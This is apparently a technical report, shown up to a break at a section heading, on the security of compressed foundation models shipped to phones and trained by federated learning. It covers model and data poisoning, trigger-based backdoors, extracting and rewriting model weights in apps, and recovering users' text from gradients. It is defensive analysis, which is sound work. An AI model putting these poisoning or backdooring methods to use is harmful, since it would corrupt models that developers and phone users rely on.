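# Security risks of shipping compressed foundation models to devices and training them there by federated learning

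## How a compressed model reaches phones and is trained there

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer pretrains on a broad body of text, images or sound and then adapts to many tasks. What it learns is stored in billions of numbers called parameters. A phone has too little memory and battery power to run the model uncompressed, so developers compress it before they ship it. The compressed model can then answer requests on the phone without a network connection. It could also be trained further there on what the owner types, says or taps. Federated learning is a way to do this without collecting everyone's data in one place. Each phone briefly trains its own copy and sends only the change in the parameters to a server, which averages the changes from many phones to update the shared model.

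These steps form a loop. The developer pretrains a model, compresses it, packages it as a file and ships it to phones. Some of the phones train it and upload their changes, the server combines them, and the developer compresses the result again and releases it. An attacker with the right access can interfere at nearly every step. Google and Apple both put compressed foundation models on phones, and both have trained models on phones by federated learning. But each company uses different models for the two, and neither reports running the whole loop on one foundation model.

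### Making the model small enough

A parameter takes up 16 or 32 bits at full precision, so a model with 3 billion parameters needs 6 gigabytes at 16 bits just to store them. The on-device model in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple's technical report on the models built into its phones and computers, has about that many parameters. Apple stores most of them in 2 bits each, which reduces the total to about three quarters of a gigabyte.

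The technique is quantization: each parameter moves to the nearest value on a coarse grid, and the file records only which grid value it was. In Apple's notation, lightly simplified, a weight w becomes

w̃ = s × (clamp(round(w / s + z), lo, hi) − z)

Here s is the scale, or grid spacing, and z is the zero point, the integer that represents zero. The clamp replaces values below lo with lo and values above hi with hi. The file stores one small integer per parameter, plus one s and one z per group of parameters.

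For example, a 4-bit format can store a weight of 0.337 as one of sixteen integers, from −8 to 7. If the largest weight in the group is 0.7, a natural scale is 0.7 / 7 = 0.1, and z can be 0. Then 0.337 / 0.1 is 3.37, which rounds to 3, and the phone computes with 0.3. Rounding permanently discards the remaining 0.037. Every other weight in the group between 0.25 and 0.35 also becomes 0.3, which means many different full-precision models shrink to the same compressed one. The model that runs on the phone also differs slightly from the one tested before rounding.

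With 2 bits, the grid has only four values, and rounding does much more damage. Apple therefore uses quantization-aware training, in which the model computes with rounded weights while the optimizer adjusts the unrounded ones. Rounding has no useful slope for the optimizer to follow, so the training procedure passes the gradient through as if the rounding weren't there. Rounding a finished model, with or without repairing it afterwards, takes less compute. Apple compresses its larger server model after training, to about 3.56 bits per parameter.

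Pruning zeroes parameters that seem unimportant. The simplest test of importance is magnitude. Pruning the smaller half of the row 0.42, −0.03, 0.01, −0.58 leaves 0.42, 0, 0, −0.58. Scattered zeros save little time unless the hardware can skip them, which is one reason to remove larger pieces. The survey *Efficient Deep Learning Infrastructures for Embedded Computing Systems* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists methods that remove single weights, whole channels and whole layers.

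Distillation instead trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. The student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next word. These carry more information than the right answer alone because they include which wrong answers were nearly right. Apple first trained its on-device model on about 14 trillion tokens (word fragments), built a larger teacher from it, and then redid the last tenth of the training with the teacher's outputs as the target. Apple therefore didn't need to prune the model's structure.

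The fourth technique, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), reduces the number of parameters that have to be trained, without shrinking the model. For example, a square matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 parameters. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. For an input x, the layer then computes Wx + BAx. B and A together have 65,536 parameters, or one for every 256 in W. The developer chooses the rank, which is 8 here. A higher rank allows richer changes but adds parameters to train. Apple trains these added matrices, called adapters, to recover quality lost in compression. Apple's various features also use adapters on top of one shared base model, and app developers can train their own.

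*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a systematization of research on the security of AI on mobile devices, describes how a model is packaged after compression. The result is usually a file in a format such as .tflite, .mlmodel or .pte that holds the weights, the sequence of operations, the expected input and output shapes, and extras such as the vocabulary. The file is then stored on a phone that the model's developer does not own, where software loads it and runs the model on the processor or an AI accelerator.

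### One round of federated training

Models are trained on the phone because the data there changes as people's habits change. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a team at Apple retrained the model that decides which app should handle a spoken request, most of the gain came from catching up with habits that had changed since the older training data was collected.

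Training proceeds in rounds, and most systems follow the template in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). Phones report to the server when they are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. The server picks some of them as clients for the round, and these clients download the current parameters and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data to compute an update. In Apple's system, for example, the update is the parameters after local training minus the parameters before it. The server collects the updates, combines them with an aggregation rule, applies the result to the shared model and starts the next round.

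The classic aggregation rule is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2016. It weights each client by how much data it trained on:

new w = old w + Σ (nₖ / n) × Δₖ

where Δₖ is the update from client k, nₖ is its number of training examples, and n is the total over all clients in the round. Suppose the server holds the full-precision weight from before, 0.337, and three clients take part.

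| Client | Examples | Share of total | Update | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| B | 30 | 0.3 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| C | 60 | 0.6 | +0.05 | +0.03 |

The contributions add up to +0.02, so the new weight is 0.357. Client A asked for the largest change and got little of it, because it had the least data. (The client itself reports how many examples it had, so an honest average depends on honest clients.)

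The developer then compresses the model again for release. On the same grid, 0.357 / 0.1 is 3.57, which rounds to 4, so the phone's copy of the weight jumps from 0.3 to 0.4, although the average change was only 0.02. A neighbouring weight of 0.31 would have moved to 0.33 and stayed at 0.3 on the phone. Nobody can therefore tell from the averaged update alone how recompression will change the model.

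Compressed weights are also awkward to train directly, because a typical training step is far smaller than the spacing of the grid and would be rounded away every time. One solution is to keep the compressed base frozen on the phone and train only a LoRA adapter, stored in more bits. This also shrinks the update that each client uploads in each round. For the matrix above, a 16-bit update to all of W takes about 34 megabytes, while B and A take 131 kilobytes, and the model has many such matrices. Avent and colleagues call communication the usual bottleneck when the clients are phones.

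Users don't normally receive a model until training is over. The developer first evaluates the candidates, sometimes on phones that took no part in training, and then launches the best one like any other software, with manual checks, a trial against the old version on some devices, and a staged rollout that the developer can reverse. This process is good at catching a model that has got worse for everybody, but it is much less clear that it would catch one that misbehaves only on rare inputs.

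### Why phones are unlike hospitals

Avent and colleagues use the term cross-silo federated learning for training a shared model among 2 to 100 clients, such as hospitals or banks. These clients are almost always online, the server can identify each one, and each can take part in every round. Cross-device federated learning can involve a million to ten billion devices. Typically 50 to 5,000 devices train in any one round, 5% or more of those drop out before finishing, and the server keeps no identifier that would let it recognize a returning device.

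In federated training for Google's keyboard, Gboard, the server can't build up much of a track record on a phone, because each phone takes part rarely and the server doesn't recognize it when it returns. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes training a Japanese language model on Google's older on-device system, with 6,500 phones a round for 3,000 rounds over 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, 8.5 million contributed, 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never completed any. The run took about 19.5 million contributions, or a little over two on average from each phone that took part. In another run, for English, no phone could have contributed more than eight times in the first 5,000 rounds.

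The data also varies from phone to phone. One person types medical shorthand all day and another writes to grandchildren in two languages, and both are honest clients whose updates will look unusual next to the average. Client selection adds bias, since phones that are available more often, or at hours when few others are, get picked more. Phone owners also have no meaningful contract with the federation. They have at most left a setting switched on, whereas a hospital that joins a federation can sign an agreement and submit to an audit, and has a reputation to lose.

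### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

Keeping the data on the phone does not fully protect it, because the model updates the phone sends contain traces of it. Two techniques address this in different ways.

Secure aggregation uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of the updates. In the best-known scheme, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its contribution and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C have the earlier contributions of +0.02, −0.03 and +0.03. A and B share the number 5.1, A and C share −2.4, and B and C share 0.7. Then A sends 0.02 + 5.1 − 2.4 = 2.72, B sends −0.03 − 5.1 + 0.7 = −4.43, and C sends 0.03 + 2.4 − 0.7 = 1.73. Each number is meaningless on its own, but together they add up to 0.02, the same as the original contributions. Real protocols use modular arithmetic and need extra steps to handle phones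 that drop out partway through. Because the server can't see individual updates, it also can't check any of them for tampering.

What secure aggregation leaves open is how much the sum, or the finished model, gives away about one person. Differential privacy puts a bound on that. Training meets the definition at level (ε, δ) if adding or removing any one phone changes the probability of any outcome only slightly:

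P(outcome with the phone) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

and the same with the two swapped. To achieve this, the system first clips each update, which means scaling it down if its overall length exceeds a fixed limit, and then adds random noise large enough to drown out any one clipped update. Ji and colleagues simulated their training with ε = 2 and δ = one in a million. An outcome could then become at most about 7.4 times as likely because one particular phone took part, leaving aside the tiny δ.

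The noise added for differential privacy lowers accuracy, and larger rounds recover some of it by spreading the noise over more clients. Apple's app-selection model reached 85.6% accuracy with ordinary central training. In the private simulation it reached 85.2% with 10,000 devices a round and 83% with 1,000, though the 1,000-device run also made far fewer passes over the data, so noise doesn't account for the whole gap. Differential privacy limits what the model leaks about its training data. Clipping also limits how far a single client can change the model, but the (ε, δ) guarantee doesn't rule out planted behaviour.

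### The vocabulary of poisoning

Data poisoning corrupts the examples clients train on, while the training program runs as intended. Model poisoning corrupts the parameters or updates directly. In the three-client round, for example, A could ignore its ten examples and send +4.20 instead of +0.20, and the new weight would be 0.757 instead of 0.357. One client has far less influence when a round includes thousands of clients and updates are clipped.

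Some poisoning only makes a model worse. A backdoor adds hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker. Huang and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign recognizer that an attacker extracts from an app, alters and puts back, so that it fails when a sign bears a particular mark. In a keyboard, the trigger might be a phrase and the behaviour a suggested link. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Accuracy on ordinary inputs is measured separately, and a well-made backdoor barely changes it.

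### What phones run and what they train

Compressed foundation models are now standard on expensive phones. Google's Gemini Nano is built into high-end phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi, Sony and Sharp, where apps on the device call on it, according to *Gemini Nano、使ってますか？* (2026), a column on the Japanese phone-news site ケータイ Watch. Google also offers a version of its open model Gemma 4 for the AI chip in Pixel phones (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*). Apple introduced a third generation of its models in 2026, again using quantization-aware training. One of its two on-device models has 3 billion parameters. The other has 20 billion, stored in flash, and activates 1 to 4 billion of them at a time. The larger model was running on Macs by October, and *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) examined it there from the outside.

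All of that is inference, which does not change the model's parameters. Apple states that it does not train its 2025 or 2026 foundation models on users' private data or interactions.

Federated training is used for much smaller models. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) describes Google's earlier uses, which included next-word prediction, detection of the phrase "Hey Google" and suggested replies in its Messages app. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025 every Gboard language model in production that was trained on user data used federated learning with differential privacy. These are the small models behind word prediction and slide typing. Gboard's proofreading feature uses a large language model, which Google tuned on synthetic text. Google used small federated models only to identify which synthetic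 examples resembled what people type. It took this approach, according to Xu and Zhang, because training large language models on phones strains the computing and communication capacity of current federated systems.

Apple's clearest recent case is its app-selection model. Ji and colleagues compared the federated version with the old one for two weeks on about 15 million devices, and the assistant had to ask users which app they meant 15.6% less often. This is a real product used at large scale, but the model chooses among apps and is not a foundation model. The 15 million figure counts the devices in the comparison, not the devices that trained the model.

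Google, meanwhile, has begun to move Gboard's training off the phone. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones upload encrypted training examples, and trusted execution environments on Google's servers train the model. These environments are hardware-isolated parts of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read, and the encryption restricts each upload to a published list of programs that may process it. An English model took three weeks to train this way, compared with two months for its predecessor, and typing speed held steady in a live trial with 3.5 million devices in each group. Google still calls this federated learning, under a definition it revised in 2024 to stress people's control over their data. It would not meet the definition that Avent and colleagues gave in 2019, which requires that raw data never leave the client. A tampered phone can still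 upload false examples, but it can no longer corrupt a model update directly because it does not compute one.

So far Google has used the new system for models of up to 10 million parameters. Apple's smaller on-device foundation model is 300 times that size. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains how Google gathers private statistics on how people use generative features on their phones, but this analysis does not change the model's parameters. A July 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues still lists on-device training among emerging research directions.

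Neither Google nor Apple reports continuous federated training of a compressed foundation model on phones, though Samsung, Meta or Microsoft may be doing something similar. Without a documented deployment, any estimate of how easily someone could poison one has to extrapolate from small production models, laboratory experiments on single stages of the loop, or simulations.

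## Who could attack each step, and what the attacker needs

Researchers have based their threat models for phone-based AI and for federated learning on reasoning about the access and resources an attacker would need, not on counts of incidents. This reasoning can show that an attack is possible in principle, but not how often anyone tries it.

### Two practical ways to poison federated training

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, describe an attacker on federated training by objective, knowledge and capability. (Two of the four authors were at Google, which runs such training.)

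An attacker may want the model to give particular wrong answers without anyone noticing, as with a backdoor, or to perform worse for all users. The attack may target a few inputs or all of them, and aim for one specific wrong answer or any wrong answer. Shejwalkar and colleagues concentrate on attacks that lower overall accuracy, partly because these are easy to miss. A developer whose model reaches 80% accuracy cannot easily tell that it would have reached 85% without the attacker.

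During training, the attacker sees either nothing of the model or all of its parameters and outputs. The paper assumes the attacker has the honest examples on the phones it controls, but rejects the idea that it could read the data on other phones.

What an attacker can do depends on how much access they have to the phone and when they get it. Unlike data poisoning, model poisoning requires breaking through the operating system's protections. Either kind of attacker could act once, before training starts, or keep adapting as training goes on.

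Shejwalkar and colleagues classify poisoning attacks by whether the attacker poisons data or the model, can see the model, and attacks once or continuously. They reject six of the eight combinations. Anyone who can rewrite updates inside a phone can also read the model there, which rules out both kinds of model poisoning without sight of the model. An attacker who can see the model has no reason to settle for anything weaker than continuous model poisoning, which rules out three more. Continuous data poisoning without sight of the model is also ruled out, because the attacker has nothing to adapt to during training. The remaining two are one-off data poisoning without sight of the model and continuous model poisoning with full sight of it.

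The argument about weaker attacks is less certain than the others, because it depends on how hard each kind of access is to get. An attacker could break into a few phones to read the model and use an ordinary app to put false examples on thousands of others. This attacker can see the model but still poisons data, because data poisoning reaches more phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues would answer that the server sends the current model to only a few phones each round, so seeing it every round would require compromising a great many phones. But an old copy may be good enough. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, by Kairouz and colleagues, lists access to an old copy ("stale whitebox" access) as a separate case, and also considers attacks in which past participants help later ones. It seems too early to rule out an attack that combines reading the model with poisoning data.

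Foundation models also weaken the assumption that a data poisoner cannot inspect the model being trained. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the phone answers requests with one model and trains another, so querying the first reveals nothing about the second. If the phone trains only a LoRA adapter on a frozen base, it would probably use the same compressed base for both answering requests and training. A data poisoner could then study most of the model on their own phone. This is an inference from how adapters work; the 2022 paper's experiments used much smaller models that classify images and shopping records.

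A data poisoner has less control over the update than a model poisoner, even with good knowledge of the model. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the larger of two numbers, x and y. Its gradient with respect to x is 1 when x is larger and 0 when y is larger. A data poisoner can't make that gradient 5 by supplying false examples, but a model poisoner can set it to 5 directly.

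Model poisoning is also much harder than data poisoning to carry out on many phones. The paper puts the practical limit at about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which would be a million and 100,000 phones respectively for an app with a billion installations. These limits come from earlier surveys and conversations with specialists, not from measured infections.

The obstacles to controlling many phones are mostly financial. An attacker could buy cheap handsets at about $25 each and break into them, rent a network of infected phones, or take over a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade anti-malware services and Android's integrity checks, and pay engineers to keep up with training code that changes often. Those engineers could make money more directly from stolen passwords or advertising fraud. An insider at the app's developer might reach a far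 larger share of phones, but could probably control the server as well.

A percentage is an odd way to express this limit, though, because the attacker's cost depends on the number of phones. At $25 each, 100,000 phones cost $2.5 million. Google's Japanese keyboard run had 35.5 million available phones, so 0.01% would be 3,550 phones, or about $89,000. For an app with a million users, it would be 100 phones, or $2,500. The limit is therefore most convincing for the largest populations. However, a $25 phone could not run the foundation models that now ship on expensive phones. If a suitable phone cost $500, the 3,550 phones would cost nearly $1.8 million.

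### Attacks on the copy in the phone

Huang and colleagues start where Shejwalkar and colleagues stop, with a finished model on somebody's phone. They distinguish three adversaries:

- An input-level adversary controls what goes into the model, and leaves the model and the phone alone.
- A model-level adversary gets at the model file, to copy it or to change its parameters.
- An execution-level adversary watches or interferes while the phone loads and runs the model, for example by reading decrypted parameters from memory.

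Huang and colleagues consider model-level attacks often the most practical, because anyone can install the app on their own phone and reverse-engineer it. Execution-level attacks are also practical on the attacker's own phone, but much harder on someone else's. Huang and colleagues consider controlling the inputs less practical, because users normally decide which images or text their phones process.

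That last judgment fits a camera app better than a language model. Most of the research Huang and colleagues cover concerns image classification, whereas an assistant that summarizes incoming messages reads text that strangers wrote. They acknowledge that future AI agents on phones may act on malicious prompts or misleading content from other apps. Exposure to outside content also matters for backdoors, because someone who poisons a shared model still has to deliver the trigger to other people's copies, and a text message is an easy way to do it.

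### The attackers, step by step

Neither scheme covers the whole loop. The two papers also don't treat the supplier of the base model or the maker of a compression tool as an attacker, so the first two rows below are inferences from what those parties handle.

| Attacker | Access | Cost | Reach | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the base model | Sets every parameter before the developer receives the model | Little for the supplier; an outsider must break in or persuade developers to adopt a tampered model | Every product built on the model | Developers and their users |
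| Compression tool | Reads and rewrites every parameter before release | Getting altered code into a tool that developers trust | Every model that passes through the tool | Developers and their users |
| Device owner | Model-level and execution-level access to one copy; false examples; after breaking into the phone, false updates | One phone and the skill to break into it | One update each time the server picks the phone; the extracted model can also help with attacks on other phones | The developer, through theft; other users, through poisoning |
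| Malware on devices | False examples through an ordinary app; with deeper access, the model, the updates and the owner's data | Infecting many phones and staying hidden | About 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, as Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate | Owners of the infected phones, and everyone who uses the shared model |
| Fake clients | Full sight of the model and free choice of updates | Passing the checks that each client is a real phone | No fixed limit once the checks fail | Everyone who uses the shared model |
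| The server | Sends out the model, picks clients, receives updates or their sum, and decides what to release | Little for the operator; an outsider must break in or recruit an insider | Every client and every user | Clients, through leaked data; all users, through an altered model |

Attacks through the supplier or the compression tool are worrying because one successful change reaches everybody, and no sampling of clients dilutes it before release. If the tool alters a few extra parameters, the tampering is also harder to notice because ordinary rounding changes nearly all of them. A developer therefore can't detect it just by checking whether the compressed model differs from the original.

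Whether an attacker can use fake clients depends on how well the server checks its clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems keep fake clients out, and argue that a company facing millions of fake accounts should fix its device checks before it deploys federated learning. That advice is sensible, but because of the assumption, their ceilings don't apply to a service with weak checks.

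A dishonest server operator could run fake clients, as Kairouz and colleagues point out, or favour phones known to be compromised. Either would undermine secure aggregation. In the three-client example, the operator learns only that the contributions add up to +0.02. But an operator who secretly runs clients B and C knows they sent −0.03 and +0.03, and can subtract these from the total to find that A sent +0.02.

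*Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024), a survey that assigns attackers to each stage of training, adds a "middleman" who alters messages between client and server, and participants who overstate their work to collect a reward. Properly encrypted connections make it difficult to alter messages. Participants have little to gain from overstating their work if the application is a keyboard that doesn't pay its users.

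Even a server that follows the protocol can recover training data from a client's update. The gradient of a linear layer is built from the layer's inputs, so the server can search for words whose internal representations match it. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) recovered text this way from gradients of Gemma 3 4B, a model about the size of those on phones. Its score for word overlap with the original text stayed above 70% under mild noise of the kind that differential privacy adds. Training only an adapter doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly, with models including the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. That attack targeted a different kind of adapter from LoRA, but *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues,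 2026) found that LoRA alone doesn't prevent leakage from image models either, at least when the server has clients train extra parameters that encode position. All three attacks need one client's separate update, which secure aggregation hides. Text attacks also usually assume that the client takes a single training step on one small batch, as *AEGIS* (2026) notes. *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that reconstruction gets much harder after several local steps, though it tested mostly image models. A server that tampers with the model to extract more runs a greater risk of detection, because clients can check the parameters for suspicious changes before they train, as *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes. Users are therefore most at risk when a server sees individual updates from very short local training.

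### How often an attacker gets into a round

A compromised phone can poison the shared model only when the server picks it. If a fraction f of all clients is compromised and the server draws n clients at random, then

P(at least one attacker in the round) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 0.01% and 1,000 clients per round, this is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, so the attacker gets into about 9.5% of rounds. Nearly always it is with a single phone, since two or more are selected in only about 0.5% of rounds. The table also includes the round size from Google's Japanese keyboard run and the higher ceiling for data poisoning.

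| Share of clients compromised | Clients per round | Rounds with an attacker | Average number of attackers per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 6,500 | 48% | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 6,500 | over 99% | 6.5 |

A larger round is more likely to include the attacker, but it also dilutes each poisoned update more. The attacker's average share of the updates over a whole run therefore doesn't depend on round size. In the Japanese run, which had 19.5 million contributions, a 0.01% share would average about 1,950 poisoned updates.

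Servers choose among phones that are idle, charging and on wi-fi. An attacker can keep a rack of phones in that state day and night, so the server would probably pick them more often than if it sampled all phones uniformly. One of Google's English runs limited each phone to eight contributions in the first 5,000 rounds. Such a cap reduces this advantage but doesn't stop an attacker who has many phones.

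Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, use similar arithmetic to argue that much of the poisoning literature assumes far too strong an attacker. In a simulation where the server draws ten of 100 clients per round, they calculate that an attacker must control at least 71 clients to have a 99% chance of at least four compromised clients in a round.

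The figure of 71 is correct if the server draws ten times and can pick the same client more than once. If it picks ten different clients, the attacker needs only 69. Both numbers are high because the requirement is demanding. An attacker with ten of the 100 clients gets four or more into fewer than 1% of rounds, but gets at least one into 67% of them. The calculation is a fair objection to experiments that fix four attackers in every round, but it doesn't show that an attacker needs four.

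Some published attacks continue for several rounds in a row. Chen, Zhao and colleagues also put the chance of attacking five rounds in a row at 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, and call it "almost impossible". But that is the chance that the server picks one particular client in five particular rounds, and an attacker can use whichever of its phones the server picks. If it controls ten of the 100 clients, the chance that at least one is picked is 0.67 in each round and 0.67⁵, or about 13%, in all five. Over 100 rounds, the chance of at least one such five-round streak is above 99%.

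The 0.001% figure is about right for a much larger federation. With 0.01% of clients compromised and 1,000 clients per round, the chance that at least one compromised client takes part in each of five given rounds is 0.095⁵, or 0.0008%. Even over 3,000 rounds, the chance of five such rounds in a row is only about 2%. With 6,500 clients per round, the chance for five given rounds rises to 2.5%, and five in a row at some point in the run is practically certain. How much such a streak helps the attacker depends on how quickly honest updates remove what the attacker planted.

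The same paper treats 1% to 10% of clients as a realistic share for the attacker. That is 100 to 1,000 times the 0.01% ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues give for model poisoning. In a simulation with 100 clients, the smallest share an attacker can control is one client, or 1%. Simulations of this size therefore provide little direct evidence about an attacker who controls one phone in 10,000.

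### Why a client can see the whole model

When the server picks a compromised phone, it sends the attacker the model. This is hard to avoid, because a client can't compute an update without the parameters. Training runs an example forward through every layer, then works backwards to find how each trainable parameter affected the error. The gradient in one layer depends on the inputs from the layers before it and on the parameters of the layers after it, so even a phone that trains only a small adapter ordinarily needs the frozen parameters around it.

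The developer can encrypt the model in transit and in storage, but the phone has to decrypt it before computing with it. An ordinary owner still can't see the parameters, which is why Shejwalkar and colleagues say that an attacker must break into the device to see the whole model. An attacker who has done so can read the parameters from memory. Running the computation in a trusted execution environment on the phone could limit what the attacker can read, but the whole training computation would have to fit inside it.

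A model poisoner who can see the whole model can apply a planned update to their own copy, check whether the hidden behaviour appears and whether ordinary accuracy holds up, and adjust the update before sending it. They can also train on the phone's unaltered data to learn what a normal update looks like. However, they can't see the updates that other clients in the round will send.

An attacker's copy of the model goes out of date as training continues. An attacker who takes part in 9.5% of rounds receives a new copy about every ten or eleven rounds. If the base is frozen and only an adapter is trained, only the adapter goes out of date, and an extracted base stays current until the developer replaces it.

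Compression can hide a little information from the attacker if the server keeps full-precision parameters but sends clients only the 4-bit version. In the earlier example, the server holds 0.337 and the phone receives 0.3, which could stand for anything between 0.25 and 0.35. The attacker can't tell whether a small change will move the server's value past 0.35 and alter the next compressed release. They can still see exactly how the current release behaves, and everyone else's phone runs that same release.

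## What studies of shipped apps show about access to the model

When a developer ships a model inside an app, anyone can often see its parameters by downloading the app and unpacking it on a computer. This doesn't require breaking into a phone, which Shejwalkar and colleagues assume is necessary. Several research teams have unpacked Android apps this way on a large scale. The apps were real products, but they mostly contained small models that recognize faces, documents and objects. The studies also treat every model as one that the app runs but never trains.

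### Copying a model out of an app

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun et al., 2020) used software to search 46,753 Android apps for machine-learning libraries and model files. The apps were trending or new on Google Play, or recently updated on two Chinese stores. The search found 1,468 apps that carried models. To check for encryption, the software measured how random the bytes in each model file looked, since encrypted data looks random. Of the 1,468 apps, 602 (41%) had unencrypted models, which anyone could copy out of the app package.

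One Chinese store supplied 1,131 of the 1,468 apps, so the 41% figure is based mostly on apps from that store. On Google Play, 74% of the machine-learning apps had unprotected models.

Because an app has to decrypt its model before running it, Sun and colleagues also ran protected apps on their own phones and looked for the decrypted model in memory. They tried 82 apps, most of them picked for popularity and variety, and got the machine-learning feature to run in only 29, partly because some of the others required a local bank account or phone number. They recovered models from 18 of the 29, which is 62%, though the paper gives 66%. This success rate covers only protected apps whose model the researchers could start. But many developers buy models from the same few suppliers, and the 18 recovered models turned up in 347 apps.

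Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, ran the same search software on about 210,000 Android apps dating from 2020 onwards. They found about 16,500 model files, which contained about 3,000 distinct models. The software could extract 48.81% of the files without encountering any protection, or 33.83% if each distinct model is counted once. These figures are shares of models, while the earlier 41% is a share of apps, so comparing them doesn't show whether developers have become more careful. Within the newer sample, the unprotected share rose over the four years to 2023.

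Copying models from memory worked much less well in the second study, in which Nayan and colleagues tried it on ten encrypted models and recovered nothing complete and useful. Some apps blocked the tool, and others required bank accounts or foreign phone numbers. Unpacking is easy to automate for thousands of apps, whereas memory extraction takes work on each one, though that work is practical for an attacker who wants one particular model.

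DeMistify, a tool from 2024, automates more of this work by tracing the code that an app uses to run its model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of attacks and defences by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), reports that DeMistify could reuse the models in 1,250 of 1,511 apps (82.73%). Someone who can run a model may still be unable to read its parameters, which an attacker needs to plan a poisoned update.

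Developers can also compile a model into machine code, so the app contains no ordinary model file. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroDeX*, used a large language model to help interpret such code. In laboratory tests, they recovered nearly identical models from 88 compiled programs that didn't use quantization. They also recovered models that behaved similarly, with an average accuracy of 72%, from eight quantized programs. Quantization made exact recovery harder but did not prevent a useful copy. If language models can do more of the reverse engineering, attacking each app should take less effort.

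Many developers adapt a public pretrained model to their task. An attacker who recognizes the public model can build a close substitute, find images that the substitute gets wrong, and try them on the app. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, fooled all ten apps they tested this way. Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, succeeded on 38 of 53 apps, or 71.7%. All 53 apps used adapted public models, so this isn't a success rate for apps in general.

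Those attacks change only the model's input, but the same shortcut matters for poisoning. If an app uses an open model such as Gemma 4 with a private adapter, an attacker can download the base model and study it without extracting anything from the app.

The percentages from these studies don't apply directly to the foundation models now on phones. The largest model Sun and colleagues list as extracted from memory was 20 megabytes, while Apple's smaller on-device model is about three quarters of a gigabyte. Larger files can still be copied. A more important difference is that Apple and Google supply their models with the phone's system software, so unpacking an app doesn't reveal them. An app that bundles its own compressed language model is much more like the apps in the studies.

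### Altering a shipped model

Apps normally load a model as read-only and lack the software to train it, but these limits do not apply to an attacker who has copied the file. REOM, a tool that researchers tested on 244 models in the .tflite format, converts such models back into a form that supports gradient computation.

DeepPayload, published in 2021, keeps the original model and adds a branch to its computation graph, the sequence of operations that the phone carries out. The branch contains a small neural network that detects a trigger. In effect, the altered model computes

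output = (1 − t) × original answer + t × attacker's answer

where t is 1 if the detector finds the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. Unless the detector raises a false alarm, ordinary inputs get the original answers. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, the detector recognized the trigger 93.5% of the time, and the attack worked on 54 of 116 apps. Its weakness is that the extra operations are visible to anyone who compares the altered graph with the original.

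TYPHON instead rewrites parameters and keeps the graph as it was. It builds a writable copy of the model and calculates new values for selected weights without training. Huang and colleagues report that it can lower accuracy or create a backdoor while the model still works well on ordinary inputs. The difficulty is finding the weights that control the behaviour the attacker wants to change. In a language model with billions of parameters, there are many more places to look. (Another attack plants a backdoor before release that stays dormant until quantization activates it.)

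THEMIS, a defence against model theft, gives the best indication of how many apps would accept rewritten weights. It alters a few weights to add a watermark, so that a developer can later recognize a stolen model. It worked on 327 of 403 Google Play apps (81%), and failed on some of the others because they detected repackaging or used an unfamiliar decryption method. An attacker could presumably rewrite weights in many of the same apps, but doing so might make the model less accurate. When THEMIS had no labelled data, its watermark reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs by up to 12.76%.

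An attacker may also want the model to waste power. Many neural networks produce intermediate values that are exactly zero, and some processors save energy by skipping them. Poisoned training examples can teach a model to produce fewer zeros while its answers stay accurate. In a 2023 experiment on a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, a phone processor, this caused a 25% battery drain. The attack has little effect on processors that don't skip zeros. It requires poisoning the training data, so the threat comes mainly from someone with access before release or from poisoned training later.

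Some attacks alter an app's code and leave the model file unchanged. Researchers modified the code that resizes, rotates or recolours an image before the model receives it, and the attack succeeded in 81.56% of 320 apps built with Google's ML Kit. A developer who checked only the model's parameters would not detect this.

### Reaching other people's phones

An attacker who alters a model on their own phone does not change anyone else's copy. To harm other users directly, they need a way to distribute the altered version.

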